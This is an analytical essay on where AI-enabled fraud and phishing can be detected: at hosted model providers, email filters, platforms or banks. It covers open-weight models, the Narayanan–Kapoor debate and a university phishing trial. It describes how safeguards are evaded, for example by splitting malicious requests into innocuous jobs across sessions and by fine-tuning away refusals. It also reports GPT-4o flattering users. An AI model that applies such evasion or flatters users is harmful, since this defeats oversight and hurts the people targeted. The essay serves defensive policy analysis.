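# Detecting AI misuse at platforms, email providers and payment networks instead of at the model

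## Where misuse of AI can be detected

A language model produces text by running a request through its weights, billions of numbers that its developer sets during training. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers, and people use the model through a website, an app or an API, which lets other software send it requests. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude work this way. Other developers publish the weights, so anyone can download the model, alter it and run it on their own or rented machines. These models are called open-weight models, and a copy that someone runs themselves is called a local model.

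A company that hosts a model receives every request and can look for signs of fraud or hacking, but when a criminal runs a model locally, its developer receives nothing. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists this inability to monitor or moderate use among five distinctive properties of open models. Local models can also be capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by over 100 experts from more than 30 countries, puts the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open ones on prominent benchmarks.

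The model's developer is only one of the parties who might notice a fraud. A deceptive email has to go through an email provider and a payment has to go through a bank, and some people argue that these later checkpoints can do most of the detection, whichever model wrote the message. Whether they are right depends on what each party can see.

### From the model to the payment

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam that covers the whole route. OpenAI's investigators named it "Date Bait". The scammers, very likely in Cambodia, posed as a dating agency and targeted young men in Indonesia.

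They began by having ChatGPT write promotional text for an escort and dating service, "Klub Romantis". At this point OpenAI could see the request, the response and the account's other activity. The text alone would not have proved much, since real dating services advertise too.

The scammers then ran the text as paid advertisements on social media, choosing keywords such as "golf" and "yachts" to reach men who liked luxury. A platform that carries an advertisement can see the advertiser's account and payment method, whom the advertisement targets and where its link leads. The platform usually can't tell which model wrote the words, but it may not need to. If the scammers had opened with an email, the email provider could similarly have inspected the sending address, the server behind it, the links and the number of recipients.

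The link led to a chatbot that played a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men on to Telegram, a messaging app. There, human workers used ChatGPT to write and translate messages that built trust and then pressed each man to complete a series of paid "tasks". The victim reads the whole conversation but believes it. A messaging service can see which accounts contact many strangers, but how much of the conversation it can read depends on the encryption.

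Finally, the money moved by bank transfer or digital wallet. The payer's bank knows the receiving account, the amount and its own customer's past behavior. It knows nothing about the receptionist, and a check for stolen passwords would find nothing wrong because the real account holder ordered the payment. The receiving bank may have a better clue if dozens of unrelated people suddenly start paying the same new account.

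OpenAI happened to see quite far down this chain because the scammers also used ChatGPT for office work. They had it analyze their accounts and write daily reports that gave each target a "kill" value, their estimate of how much they could extract in a last payment. These inputs suggested that the scammers had hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure. The banks and wallet companies could have checked the payments without knowing why they were made.

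If the same people had used a local model, the advertisements, Telegram accounts and payments would have been just as visible, but OpenAI would have lost its view of the operation, including the daily reports.

### What the provider of a hosted model can do

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) gives a fairly full list of a provider's options. Anthropic trains Claude to decline some requests, such as those for malicious code or fraudulent content. It also checks conversations as they happen with classifiers, which are models it has prompted or trained to recognize particular kinds of violation. If a classifier flags a likely attempt to produce spam, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's answer. In a narrow set of cases, the system can stop the answer. Anthropic can also warn a user or close the account.

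Much of the useful evidence is in an account's history. Translating one affectionate message is innocent, but translating four hundred to different strangers, each ending in a request for a deposit, suggests a scam. To find cases like this, Anthropic's software summarizes individual interactions and then analyzes the summaries together, which can reveal behavior that looks harmful only in aggregate. Investigators also compare an account's activity with ordinary use and check it against outside reports of attacks.

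OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that a meaningful share of the suspicious activity the company finds consists of requests that could be innocent or abusive depending on context, like modifying code or building a website. So its investigators look for patterns of behavior and put less weight on single exchanges.

Refusals alone are easy for a patient user to get around. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a user who was building fake login pages and spying software. Claude refused nine out of ten of the openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less well once the user split the work into small jobs across later sessions. Each job looked like ordinary web development, and only someone looking across the sessions could have seen what the jobs were for.

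Providers can also pass on what they learn. In one 2025 case, OpenAI banned a group of accounts used to draft phishing emails (deceptive messages that seek a click, a password or money). At least one of the email addresses used to register those accounts had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages. An email provider can act on such a match, which exists only because the user had to register somewhere. After Anthropic exposed an influence operation, OpenAI also connected it to a group whose accounts OpenAI had closed the year before.

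### What remains when the model runs locally

When a developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests, the refusals are part of the weights, so anyone who downloads the model gets them too. Many casual users will never try to remove them. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that anyone who has the weights can undo the safety training by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples they choose. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. With enough data and effort, fine-tuning can disable the safeguards of any model, so a developer can only hope to make this difficult.

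Developers can guard against some dangers more durably by leaving the dangerous material out of the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which this protected against harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defenses added after training. But according to Casper and colleagues, the evidence so far favors filtering out whole scientific or engineering domains, and filtering does not build durable safeguards against simpler tendencies such as toxicity. It is hard to see what a developer could filter out to prevent fraud, because a model that can write a polite business email can also write a fraudulent one.

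Classifiers that run outside the model are even easier to bypass. A developer can publish them alongside the weights, but the user can choose not to run them.

Once people download a model, its developer cannot monitor how they use it. The developer has no logs to read, no accounts to review or close and no customers to identify, so it has no leads to share. It also cannot recall the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded over three million times a month from the website Hugging Face. OpenAI cannot recall those copies. Hugging Face could delete its own copy, which would deter casual users, but people who already have the model could keep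 it and share it.

Companies that host open-weight models and sell access to them can monitor their customers much as OpenAI does. A user can avoid this monitoring by renting bare machines and installing the model there.

Banning an account may not stop a system that the user built with the provider's model. Anthropic found that a subscriber, probably a consultant in Bamako, had used Claude to engineer a platform that monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, which ended Claude's help with the design but did not affect the platform, because it ran on local models at the customer's own site.

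OpenAI had a similar case with a user linked to Chinese law enforcement. The user asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. Later the same user asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help and described wider operations that used local models. OpenAI seems to have learned this because the user kept coming back for help with editing. If the user had done everything on a local model, OpenAI would have had no record of the refusal or the reports.

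*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (August 2026) treats prevention as insufficient once a model's weights are public. It recommends work on tracing harmful models and making society more resilient to misuse. Email filters and checks by banks, which long predate language models, provide this kind of resilience.

### How to judge a checkpoint

A checkpoint can err by letting harmful attempts through or by stopping legitimate activity. Its catch rate is the share of harmful attempts it stops, and its miss rate is the share it lets through. A false positive is a legitimate message, account or payment that it flags as harmful.

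An email service might handle a million messages a day, 10,000 of them fraudulent. If its filter catches 95% of the fraud, it stops 9,500 fraudulent messages and delivers 500. If it also wrongly flags 0.5% of the 990,000 legitimate messages, that adds 4,950 false positives, about a third of everything it flags. A stricter filter would deliver less fraud but lose more legitimate mail. Because legitimate messages far outnumber fraudulent ones, even a tiny false positive rate annoys many people, which limits how strict any service is willing to be.

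The catch rate also doesn't measure how many fraudulent messages get through. If AI made fraud so cheap that attempts rose tenfold, a filter with the same catch rate would let through 5,000 fraudulent messages a day instead of 500.

Measuring a catch rate is hard because it requires a count of all harmful attempts, including those nobody noticed. A collection of caught messages can't provide that count, however large it is. The 9,500 messages in the example would be the same whether 500 others were missed or 50,000. The collection may also misrepresent fraud, because careless people are easier to catch. For example, a few of the users OpenAI found in Cambodia had asked ChatGPT for tax advice and given their occupation as "scammer". The scammers who escaped notice may have been more careful.

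To estimate how much misuse it misses, a service needs evidence that does not depend on its own filter. It can have people check a random sample of delivered messages, send itself test frauds, or count victims' complaints, although many victims never complain. Good evidence of this kind is scarce. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there is little concrete evidence about how well most resilience measures work against harms from AI.

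The same problem affects the figures that model providers publish. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, up from the 1.45 million Anthropic reported for the previous six months. The nearly eightfold increase could come from more misuse, more users or better detection, and the total includes bans for breaking other rules, such as using Claude from an unsupported country. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans. There were probably more than 42,000 false positives, since many people who lose an account unfairly won't appeal. None of these figures show how many abusers Anthropic missed.

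Published case studies also have a selection bias. Anthropic, for example, describes the cases in its September 2026 report as its most notable and novel ones, not as typical misuse. Case studies are therefore good evidence that a kind of misuse happens but poor evidence of how often it does.

### Three meanings of "caught"

When people say a company "caught" a scam, they can mean three different things. The company may have blocked the scam before it did harm, as when a filter keeps an email out of the inbox or a bank holds a payment. It may have removed the scam after people had seen it, for example by taking down an advertisement that some had already clicked on. Or it may have published a description of the operation, which does not stop the scam directly but warns potential victims and helps other companies look for it.

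OpenAI banned the Date Bait accounts and then exposed the operation, but only after the scam had caused harm. OpenAI estimated that the scammers were likely defrauding hundreds of people a month. The bans also took away only the scammers' writing tool. Stopping the rest of the operation was up to the companies that ran the advertisements, messaging accounts and payments.

A model's refusal prevents only one piece of text, and the user can get that text elsewhere, as the campaign against the Japanese prime minister suggests. Holding a payment is more useful because the victim still has the money at that point.

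The benefit of removing a scam advertisement depends heavily on speed. But when a company reports how many it removed, one that ran for a month counts the same as one that ran for an hour, even though it had far longer to reach victims.

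## The argument for detecting misuse where outputs are used

In March 2024 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a newsletter essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, that the main defenses against AI misuse should be outside the model. They compare trying to build a model nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer nobody can use for bad things. Their main example is phishing.

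### Why the model can't tell

A scammer might ask a model to write an email that warns an employee about an urgent project deadline and tells her to open the attached file. Managers send emails like this every day. The scammer's email is phishing because of the attachment, or the web page behind a link, and the scammer never has to show either to the model.

A scammer and a manager can send the model the same request. A developer could reliably prevent phishing emails only by training the model to refuse to write any emails, which would also end legitimate uses such as marketing. If the developer trains the model to refuse only some email requests, it will turn away some innocent people and still help some scammers.

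Narayanan and Kapoor think developers may be able to fix jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. But a scammer doesn't need a jailbreak to get a model to write an email about a deadline.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about disinformation. Even if a model refused to write anything false, a propagandist could have it summarize real news stories accurately and add the misleading context afterwards. This might not make the propaganda much less effective. They cite research which found that true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times more than false information did.

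They conclude that defenders should concentrate on "attack surfaces", the places where attackers use a model's output. For phishing, that means email scanners and blocklists of malicious web addresses. A scanner can examine the link and the attachment, which the model never received, whether a person or a model wrote the text. Engineers have also had a couple of decades to improve these tools against human scammers.

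This is a good argument against relying on refusals, but a weaker one against relying on model providers, because they can also review an account's whole history. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor concede

They describe the ability to monitor queries as a notable potential advantage of closed models. They consider finding misuse afterwards a far easier technical problem than making the model itself safe. An analyst who reviews an account may have hundreds of queries to go on and only has to decide whether the account as a whole broke the rules. The analyst can also wait for evidence that didn't exist when the user typed the first request. For example, if a disinformation campaign turns up on social media and its posts match text that the account generated, the match is evidence of what the user intended. The risk of losing an account or facing prosecution may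 also deter some people from trying.

In 2024, AI developers disclosed so little that nobody outside the companies could say how well their misuse detection worked. Narayanan and Kapoor could point to only one small exception, a blog post about Microsoft's and OpenAI's efforts against hacking groups. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published many more cases, but these don't show what share of misuse the companies catch.

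Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that some content, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, is harmful however it is used, and they think models should refuse to produce it. Their original example was sexual images of people who had not consented, but a reader pointed out that a model can't determine who has consented. Many developers get around this by having their models refuse to generate any nudes. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that a worthwhile tradeoff, whereas refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify. So even when a model lacks context, a defense inside the model can make sense if people would lose little from it refusing the whole category.

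Narayanan and Kapoor's last concession is that downstream defenses "impose a great cost on the rest of society". For example, now that any photograph might be AI-generated, everyone has to find new ways of judging whether a picture is real. Meanwhile, the developers keep the profits from the beneficial uses. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers have a moral duty to share the burden but see no legal tool that would make them. As a start, they suggest requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse, though this wouldn't catch a scammer who runs a model locally.

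Downstream defenders also need some warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. Narayanan and Kapoor want testers to find out by building realistic attacks, such as a bot that can argue persuasively about politics over a long period. They would give this job to outsiders because developers have an incentive not to learn how their models can be misused. A developer that discovers its model is good for hacking, and can't prevent that use, has to admit that it is knowingly releasing a hacking tool.

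### Marginal risk

If email filters are the main defense against scam emails, it may not matter much whether a scammer's model is open or closed. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted separate evidence on whether openness matters for each kind of misuse. With Bommasani and others, they had just published a six-step method for gathering that evidence, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. The method estimates marginal risk, the risk that open models add beyond what closed models and older tools already make possible.

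The group tried the method on earlier studies, including a 2023 paper by Julian Hazell on using language models to scale up spear phishing (phishing tailored to its recipient). The six steps are listed below with the group's comments on Hazell's paper.

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. Hazell did this clearly: low-skilled scammers plan the campaign and leave the writing to a model.
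2. Work out how much harm happens without open models. Hazell gave examples of successful scams but no broader account of how much damage spear phishing does.
3. Work out how well existing defenses handle that harm. Email services and operating systems already have protections against phishing, and Hazell said little about how effective they are.
4. Look for evidence that open models make things worse. For spear phishing, this could be evidence that scammers with open models get past the filters more often than scammers without them. Hazell did not examine this.
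5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the new risk. Hazell discussed AI-based defenses, but not how robust the existing ones are or whether anyone needs more.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties. One reason to worry about AI-written phishing is the assumption that existing defenses will fail. Another is the assumption that writing emails used to be expensive enough to hold scammers back. Hazell analyzed neither.

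Hazell had good evidence that models can write the emails, but it doesn't show how many more people would fall for a scam.

Kapoor and colleagues found that six of the seven studies they examined were incomplete. On their own, these studies can't establish that open models increase the risk or that the risk is low, though Kapoor and colleagues say that being incomplete doesn't make them wrong. People who like open models sometimes leave out that the studies can't show the risk is low. When the group applied the method to two harms themselves, they found that the marginal risk was low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities and considerable for sexual images of people who had not consented.

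The method has limits, some of which its inventors list. It covers only known risks, and it provides no way to weigh the risks of an open release against the benefits. Small increases in risk also add up. If each new model is only slightly riskier than the last, every release looks acceptable while the total risk keeps rising, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes as a "boiling frog" scenario. For example, if each release raised the number of successful scams by 3%, 24 releases would roughly double it. To avoid this, companies or regulators would have to decide in advance how much total risk they will tolerate. The report adds that better defenses could keep the marginal risk low even as models improve.

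A comparison made on release day can also go out of date, because users can fine-tune the model afterwards. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore recommends setting explicit triggers for re-evaluating a model. It also says that most evaluations still don't systematically compare open models with existing tools and closed models, more than two years after Kapoor and colleagues asked for this. Casper and colleagues still consider it unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

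### The debate since 2024

The legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe answered the original essay within two months in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). O'Keefe agrees with a number of the essay's points but rejects the general claim in its title. In O'Keefe's view, it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model, and sometimes in the larger system or the setting where people use it. Choosing well takes skill and care, and blanket statements that exclude either level don't help.

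O'Keefe seems right about the title. But the two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor already allowed exceptions and said that training models to refuse isn't useless. They still disagree about the default. Narayanan and Kapoor would defend against misuse downstream unless there is a reason to do it at the model, while O'Keefe would decide case by case.

The pair restated their view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in 2025. This time they describe phishing as a chain of steps: scan social media, pick out targets, write the messages, use the stolen passwords. They argue that no step is malicious by itself and that the plan connecting the steps exists only in the attacker's own code. They also reject the obvious fix of giving the model much more information about its user so that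 it can judge the user's intentions, because a system with access to everyone's personal data would itself be a security risk.

The claim about the attacker's code was easier to defend when models mostly wrote text. If a scammer has a single AI agent do the whole job, from collecting personal details to trying the stolen passwords, most of the plan passes through the model, and a hosted model's provider can see it. The missing-context argument therefore gets weaker for hosted models as agents do more. This makes little difference for local models, because no provider can see how they are used.

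Narayanan and Kapoor now describe their recommendation as resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They contrast this with nonproliferation, which means limiting who can get powerful AI. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they defended resilience against the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI risks may justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies can release. One of their arguments is that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restricting the closed ones gains only months. Defenses spread across society don't depend on a single point of control.

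They also admit that many schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies have poor defenses and will be at real risk. And they admit that governments have so far done little about resilience, which requires many agencies and companies to act and is much harder than putting demands on a few AI companies. Someone could therefore agree that downstream defenses would be best but doubt that anyone will build them in time.

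In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, the security engineer Eric Rescorla (2026) also concludes that misuse has to be addressed where outputs are used, but is less optimistic about the results. Rescorla argues that nobody can prevent misuse at the source because sophisticated users can always turn to open models. But Rescorla also thinks many of the later checkpoints don't work well, because much malicious content can't be reliably detected at all.

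In one of Rescorla's cases, from 2025, a mother paid $15,000 after hearing a cloned version of her daughter's voice say that she was in legal trouble. An email filter could have inspected the links in a message, but a phone call has no links, and people have no widely accepted secure way to prove who they are on a call. Some networks can authenticate the number a call comes from, but that doesn't help much when the caller says she has lost her phone. The bank may be the only checkpoint left, and the payment request it receives comes from its real customer.

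Critics of open models draw a different conclusion from the same facts. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models*, responds to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Many of the defenses Amodei proposes depend on a company controlling or watching its model, and the post argues that open models are likely to undermine most or all of them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) takes a middle position. It argues that openness can undermine safety if nobody can monitor and respond to misuse, so developers should add safeguards while governments invest in resilience.

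In July 2026, Nvidia organized an open letter against possible US limits on open-weight models, Mike Masnick (2026) reported in Techdirt. OpenAI and Google signed it days after it came out, and Anthropic did not sign. Rescorla doubts that such limits would stop criminals, because capable open models are already widely available.

### When later detection can make up for the loss

Some simple arithmetic helps to separate these disagreements. Suppose scammers make N attempts using a hosted model. The provider catches a share u of them, and a later checkpoint, such as an email filter, misses a share m of the rest. The number that succeed is then

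N(1 − u)m.

If everyone moves to local models, u falls to zero and Nm attempts succeed. The table uses invented numbers: a million attempts, a provider that catches 20% and a filter that misses 1%.

| Situation | Attempts | Provider stops | Filter stops | Succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 792,000 | 8,000 |
| Local model | 1,000,000 | 0 | 990,000 | 10,000 |
| Local model, attempts triple | 3,000,000 | 0 | 2,970,000 | 30,000 |

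Losing the provider adds 2,000 successful scams, because the filter would have caught 198,000 of the 200,000 attempts the provider was stopping. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore depends on a good filter. If the filter missed half of all attempts, losing the same provider would add 100,000 successful scams.

Later detection can fully replace the provider's only if the checkpoint improves enough to make up for the loss. If attempts grow by a factor of k, the checkpoint's miss rate has to fall from m to m(1 − u)/k. The filter in the example would have to cut its miss rate from 1% to 0.8% if attempts don't grow, which seems manageable, but to about 0.27% if they triple. Making the filter stricter would produce more false positives.

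In this example the growth in attempts does far more damage than the loss of monitoring. But not all of the growth would count as marginal risk. If scammers could have tripled their attempts with a hosted model or cheap human labor, the extra 20,000 successes are a reason to improve the filter, but little evidence about whether developers should publish weights.

The formula also assumes independence, meaning that the attempts the provider catches would be just as likely to get past the filter as the attempts it misses. This could easily be false. If the provider mostly catches careless scammers whose crude emails the filter would have stopped anyway, losing the provider adds no successes, and the total stays at 8,000. If it catches skilled scammers whose emails would get past the filter half the time, losing it adds 100,000 successes, for a total of 108,000. The provider's catch rate is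 20% in both cases, so we can't tell from that rate alone how much the monitoring helps. We would need to know what happens to the same attempts at both checkpoints, which would require the companies to share their data.

A provider's leads, such as the email addresses phishers register with, can also improve the filter. Without those leads, m may rise, so the formula may underestimate the loss.

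On the other hand, u may overstate how much misuse the provider prevents, because banned users can switch to a local model. If half of them do, the provider prevents only 10% of attempts. In the example, 9,000 scams then succeed, compared with 10,000 without the bans. If all of them switch, the bans prevent nothing, although the provider may still have learned something useful to pass on.

Nobody seems to know how many banned users switch to local models. Setting one up takes some effort, which probably puts off casual users. But Rescorla cites evidence that after a large site for sexual deepfakes closed in 2025, the activity moved to other sites without decreasing overall. If banned scammers behave the same way, open models have already removed much of the value of monitoring closed ones. One more user switching to a local model would then make little difference, but partly because monitoring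 had already lost that value.

### When one success is a disaster

Counting successes makes sense for fraud, where each one does limited harm and a bank can sometimes get the money back. It makes much less sense for an attack that could kill thousands of people, where what matters is the chance that even one attempt gets through. If N independent attempts reach a checkpoint with miss rate m, that chance is

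1 − (1 − m)^N.

If a checkpoint misses 1% of attempts, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is about 63%. An email provider would be pleased to stop 99 out of 100 frauds, but when a single success would be a disaster, the same catch rate makes a disaster more likely than not. To lower the chance to 1%, the checkpoint could miss only about one attempt in 10,000. A provider that independently caught 20% of the attempts would lower the chance only from 63% to about 55%.

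Here too, it matters whether the attackers' chances of success are independent. Suppose all 100 attackers use the same method, and there is a 1% chance that the checkpoint cannot detect it. Then the chance that at least one attacker succeeds is only 1%, but in that case all 100 do. Real attackers probably fall somewhere between this case and full independence, and they can learn from each other's failures.

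The number of attempts isn't fixed either. Narayanan and Kapoor would stop biological attacks where people buy materials and order DNA, but a buyer turned down by one supplier may be able to try another. Unless the first supplier warns the others, one determined person can make many of the 100 attempts alone.

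## Phishing written by local models and the email filters that receive it

Phishing was Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of misuse that an email scanner can recognize but a model can't. When a model runs locally, its provider can't see what it writes. How well email scanning compensates for this depends on which parts of an email reveal the fraud and how many fraudulent emails still get through.

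### How an email provider judges a message

Email originally let anyone put any address in the "From" line. To fix this, an organization can now publish a list of the servers that may send its mail (a standard called SPF) and have them sign each message cryptographically (DKIM). A third standard, DMARC, lets the organization tell other providers what to do with mail that fails these checks. Google uses DMARC to protect Gmail users from forged senders. The checks show which domain (the part of an address after the @ sign) a message came from, but not whether the domain's owner is honest.

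Email providers also consider the sender's reputation. They trust a domain that has sent ordinary mail for ten years more than one registered last week that is already sending thousands of messages.

Email filters also check a message's links and attachments. Google compares links with known malicious addresses, looks for similar addresses, and can warn users when they click. Its malware scanner processes more than 300 billion attachments a week, and Gmail can open a suspicious file in an isolated virtual computer to see what it does. Of the malicious documents Gmail blocks, 63% differ from day to day, so a list of known bad files would not be enough to catch them.

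A large provider can also look at volume, such as the same message arriving in thousands of inboxes within minutes. Finally, software can check the text for typical signs of fraud, such as an urgent request for a password. Gmail holds back fewer than 0.05% of messages, on average, for a closer look. Providers can also remove a message after delivery if they learn it was malicious.

Of these signals, only the text depends directly on who or what wrote it. A language model can't give a scammer's domain a good reputation or make a malicious link harmless. Microsoft's *AI vs. AI* (2025) describes a phishing campaign whose attachment contained code that an AI had probably written. Microsoft blocked it using evidence about the servers, the impersonation and the pattern of delivery. It considers these signals "largely unaffected" by whether a person or a model wrote the code, though its example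 is a single small campaign.

A filter can easily recognize an email sent in thousands of identical copies. If a language model writes a different email to each recipient, the filter has to look for similarities elsewhere, such as in the sender or the link. *PiMRef* (2025), which presents a new phishing detector, reports that personalized emails written by a language model evaded almost all the detectors tested.

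### Bulk and personalized email

Scammers used to choose between phishing that was cheap and ineffective and phishing that was expensive and effective, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* (2024). Bulk phishing sends everyone the same message. It fails to trick most people but still makes money because it costs so little, Columbia computer scientist Asaf Cidon told Columbia Magazine. Spear phishing works much better, but someone had to research each target.

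A filter can compare thousands of similar messages in a bulk phishing campaign, but a single tailored email may look like ordinary correspondence. The hardest case is probably business email compromise, in which a scammer poses as an executive or colleague to get money or data from an employee. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) reports that between April and June 2026, 87–92% of the first messages in these scams were generic openers such as "Are you at your desk?" The scammer asks for money after the victim replies.

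This is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which relies on the scanner receiving a harmful link or attachment. When the whole message is "Are you at your desk?", the scanner can learn no more from its content than the model could. The scanner can still check whether the sender's address matches the executive's name, and use whatever the provider knows about that address. But an attacker doesn't need a language model to write such a short message. A model would be more useful in the conversation that follows.

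### What the providers' figures count

According to Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe*, Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing attempts and malware, and stops nearly 10 million spam emails a minute, or about 14 billion a day. If those 14 billion were exactly 99.9% of the total, about 14 million a day would still arrive. Google doesn't explain there how it counts the messages it misses or give a separate rate for phishing.

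A combined rate like this is almost useless for judging how well a filter catches spear phishing, because spear phishing is so rare. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, by Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, cites a 2023 report in which the email security company Barracuda put spear phishing at 0.1% of phishing emails but linked it to 66% of data breaches. If the 0.1% figure is right, a filter could block 99.9% of phishing emails and still miss every spear phishing email.

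In a comparison of email filters, Microsoft (2026) reports that its Defender product missed 59% fewer serious threats per 1,000 users than the closest competitor of one type. Because the rate is per user, it doesn't show what share of attacks Defender missed. Two missed emails per 1,000 users could be two out of 2,000 attacks or two out of four. Microsoft also reports that Defender removed 96% of the malicious messages that were removed after reaching the inbox. This figure leaves out any message that no product ever recognized.

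Microsoft and Proofpoint, which sell competing email filters, report very different figures for how much a second filter catches after Microsoft's. Microsoft found that adding another company's product behind Defender increased the number of malicious messages caught by only 0.13% on average. Proofpoint's *Seeing the Full Picture* reports that, across assessments at 696 customers, a median of 27.1% of the threats Proofpoint blocked had got past Microsoft. Part of the gap may come from the denominators. Microsoft divides the extra catches by everything Defender caught, while Proofpoint divides by the threats it blocked, so neither figure is a share of all attacks. Proofpoint's figures also come from trials of its product, and companies that try a new filter may be unhappy with their old one.

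### A trial with 7,741 university staff

Czybik and colleagues (USENIX Security 2026) tested personalized phishing emails written by local models during the regular phishing training at the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, which has 7,741 staff. They assumed an attacker who avoids hosted models to escape detection, so they generated the personalized emails with open-weight models on their own hardware.

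They found public information online for 4,010 of the staff. Of these, 3,310 received an email tailored by the models, and 100 received one that a senior security researcher wrote by hand after five minutes of research and two minutes of writing. Everyone else received one of two generic emails, either a password-reset message based on the university's earlier training or an invitation, written by GPT-4o, to a staff survey. Anyone who clicked the link in any email saw a page explaining the exercise.

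| Email | Sent | Delivered | Clicked | Clicks as share of sent | Clicks as share of delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized by local models | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% | 10.4% |
| Personalized by hand | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.0% | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by GPT-4o | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 3.6% | 4.1% |

The paper mainly compares the models' personalized emails, at 10.0%, with the generic ones, at 3.7% and 4.1%, and the handwritten ones, at 24.2%. The 10.0% is a share of emails sent, while the other three figures are shares of emails delivered. As a share of emails delivered, the 10.0% becomes 10.4%, which changes the comparison little.

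A bigger problem is that everyone who got a personalized email had some public information online, while 86% of those who got a generic email had none. Some of that 86% may hardly use their university accounts, which would lower their click rate whatever the email contained.

The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 randomly chosen people who did have public information. Of the 547 that arrived, 32 (5.9%) led to a click. The paper reports that personalization almost tripled the click rate. Against this fairer baseline, it still seems to work, but it multiplied the rate by only about 1.8. Because 32 clicks is a small number, the true factor could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.3 to 2.5.

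More information about a person didn't make the emails more effective. The third of recipients with the longest profiles clicked 6.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for those with short profiles and 12.1% for those with medium ones. Czybik and colleagues found that models given more material paraphrased more and kept fewer concrete details, which may explain the drop. Another possibility is that people with a large public presence are more careful with email. They also clicked slightly less on some of the generic emails, though that difference could easily be chance.

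The security researcher's emails were more than twice as effective as the models', but a scammer may still prefer the models' because they cost far less. The models' emails cost about $120 for all 4,010 people with public information, or $0.03 each, mostly for renting a graphics card. The researcher's 100 emails took 11 hours and 40 minutes, or $2.33 each at an assumed wage of $20 an hour. A click then costs roughly $10 when a person writes the emails and $0.30 when a model does. These figures leave out servers, domains and the work of getting the emails delivered, but they suggest that scammers can now personalize emails cheaply.

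Models may also match people at writing phishing emails. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026) reports an experiment with 101 participants in which 54% clicked on fully automated AI emails, the same share as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for control emails. These rates are not directly comparable with Braunschweig's because the setting was different and the groups were small.

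Open-weight models don't seem to be far behind closed ones at writing personalized phishing emails. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) tested several models by having them write emails based on people's social media posts, which other models then judged. The judges rated 75% of the emails from Meta's open-weight Llama and 85% of those from Google's open-weight Gemma as personalized, compared with 87–92% for closed models and 8.6% for a collection of real phishing emails. The paper attributes the advantage over real phishing mainly to the social media information and less to the models' fluency.

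The Braunschweig staff were also better prepared than ordinary victims. They knew that a phishing exercise was coming, had received training material a week before it started, and had instructions not to click on anything suspicious. People without this preparation would probably click more. However, a click may not lead to a successful fraud, because the victim might notice that a login page is fake, a second login step might make a stolen password useless, or a bank might stop the payment.

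### Would the filter have stopped these emails?

The click rates measure only how often people clicked after an email reached them. They don't show whether the university's spam filter would have blocked the emails, because the university had put the researchers' server on the filter's whitelist, a list of senders whose mail it lets through.

The paper also reports that the university's commercial spam filter and threat management system flagged only 1 of 3,949 attack emails. Taken at face value, this catch rate of 0.03% means that email filters are a very poor substitute for monitoring by the model's provider.

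But Czybik and colleagues report very little about this test. They don't name the products or their settings, and 3,949 doesn't match the size of any group in the trial. They also don't say how many ordinary phishing emails the same filter would have caught. It is unclear where the links in the test emails led. In the trial, they led to a harmless training page, and if the test used the same links, there was no malicious website for the filter to find. A real phishing email has to lead somewhere harmful or get the victim to reply, which gives defenders more to detect.

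It is easy to see how much depends on the missing number. If scammers send N personalized emails, a filter misses a share m of them, and a share c of the people who receive one click, the number of clicks is

Nmc.

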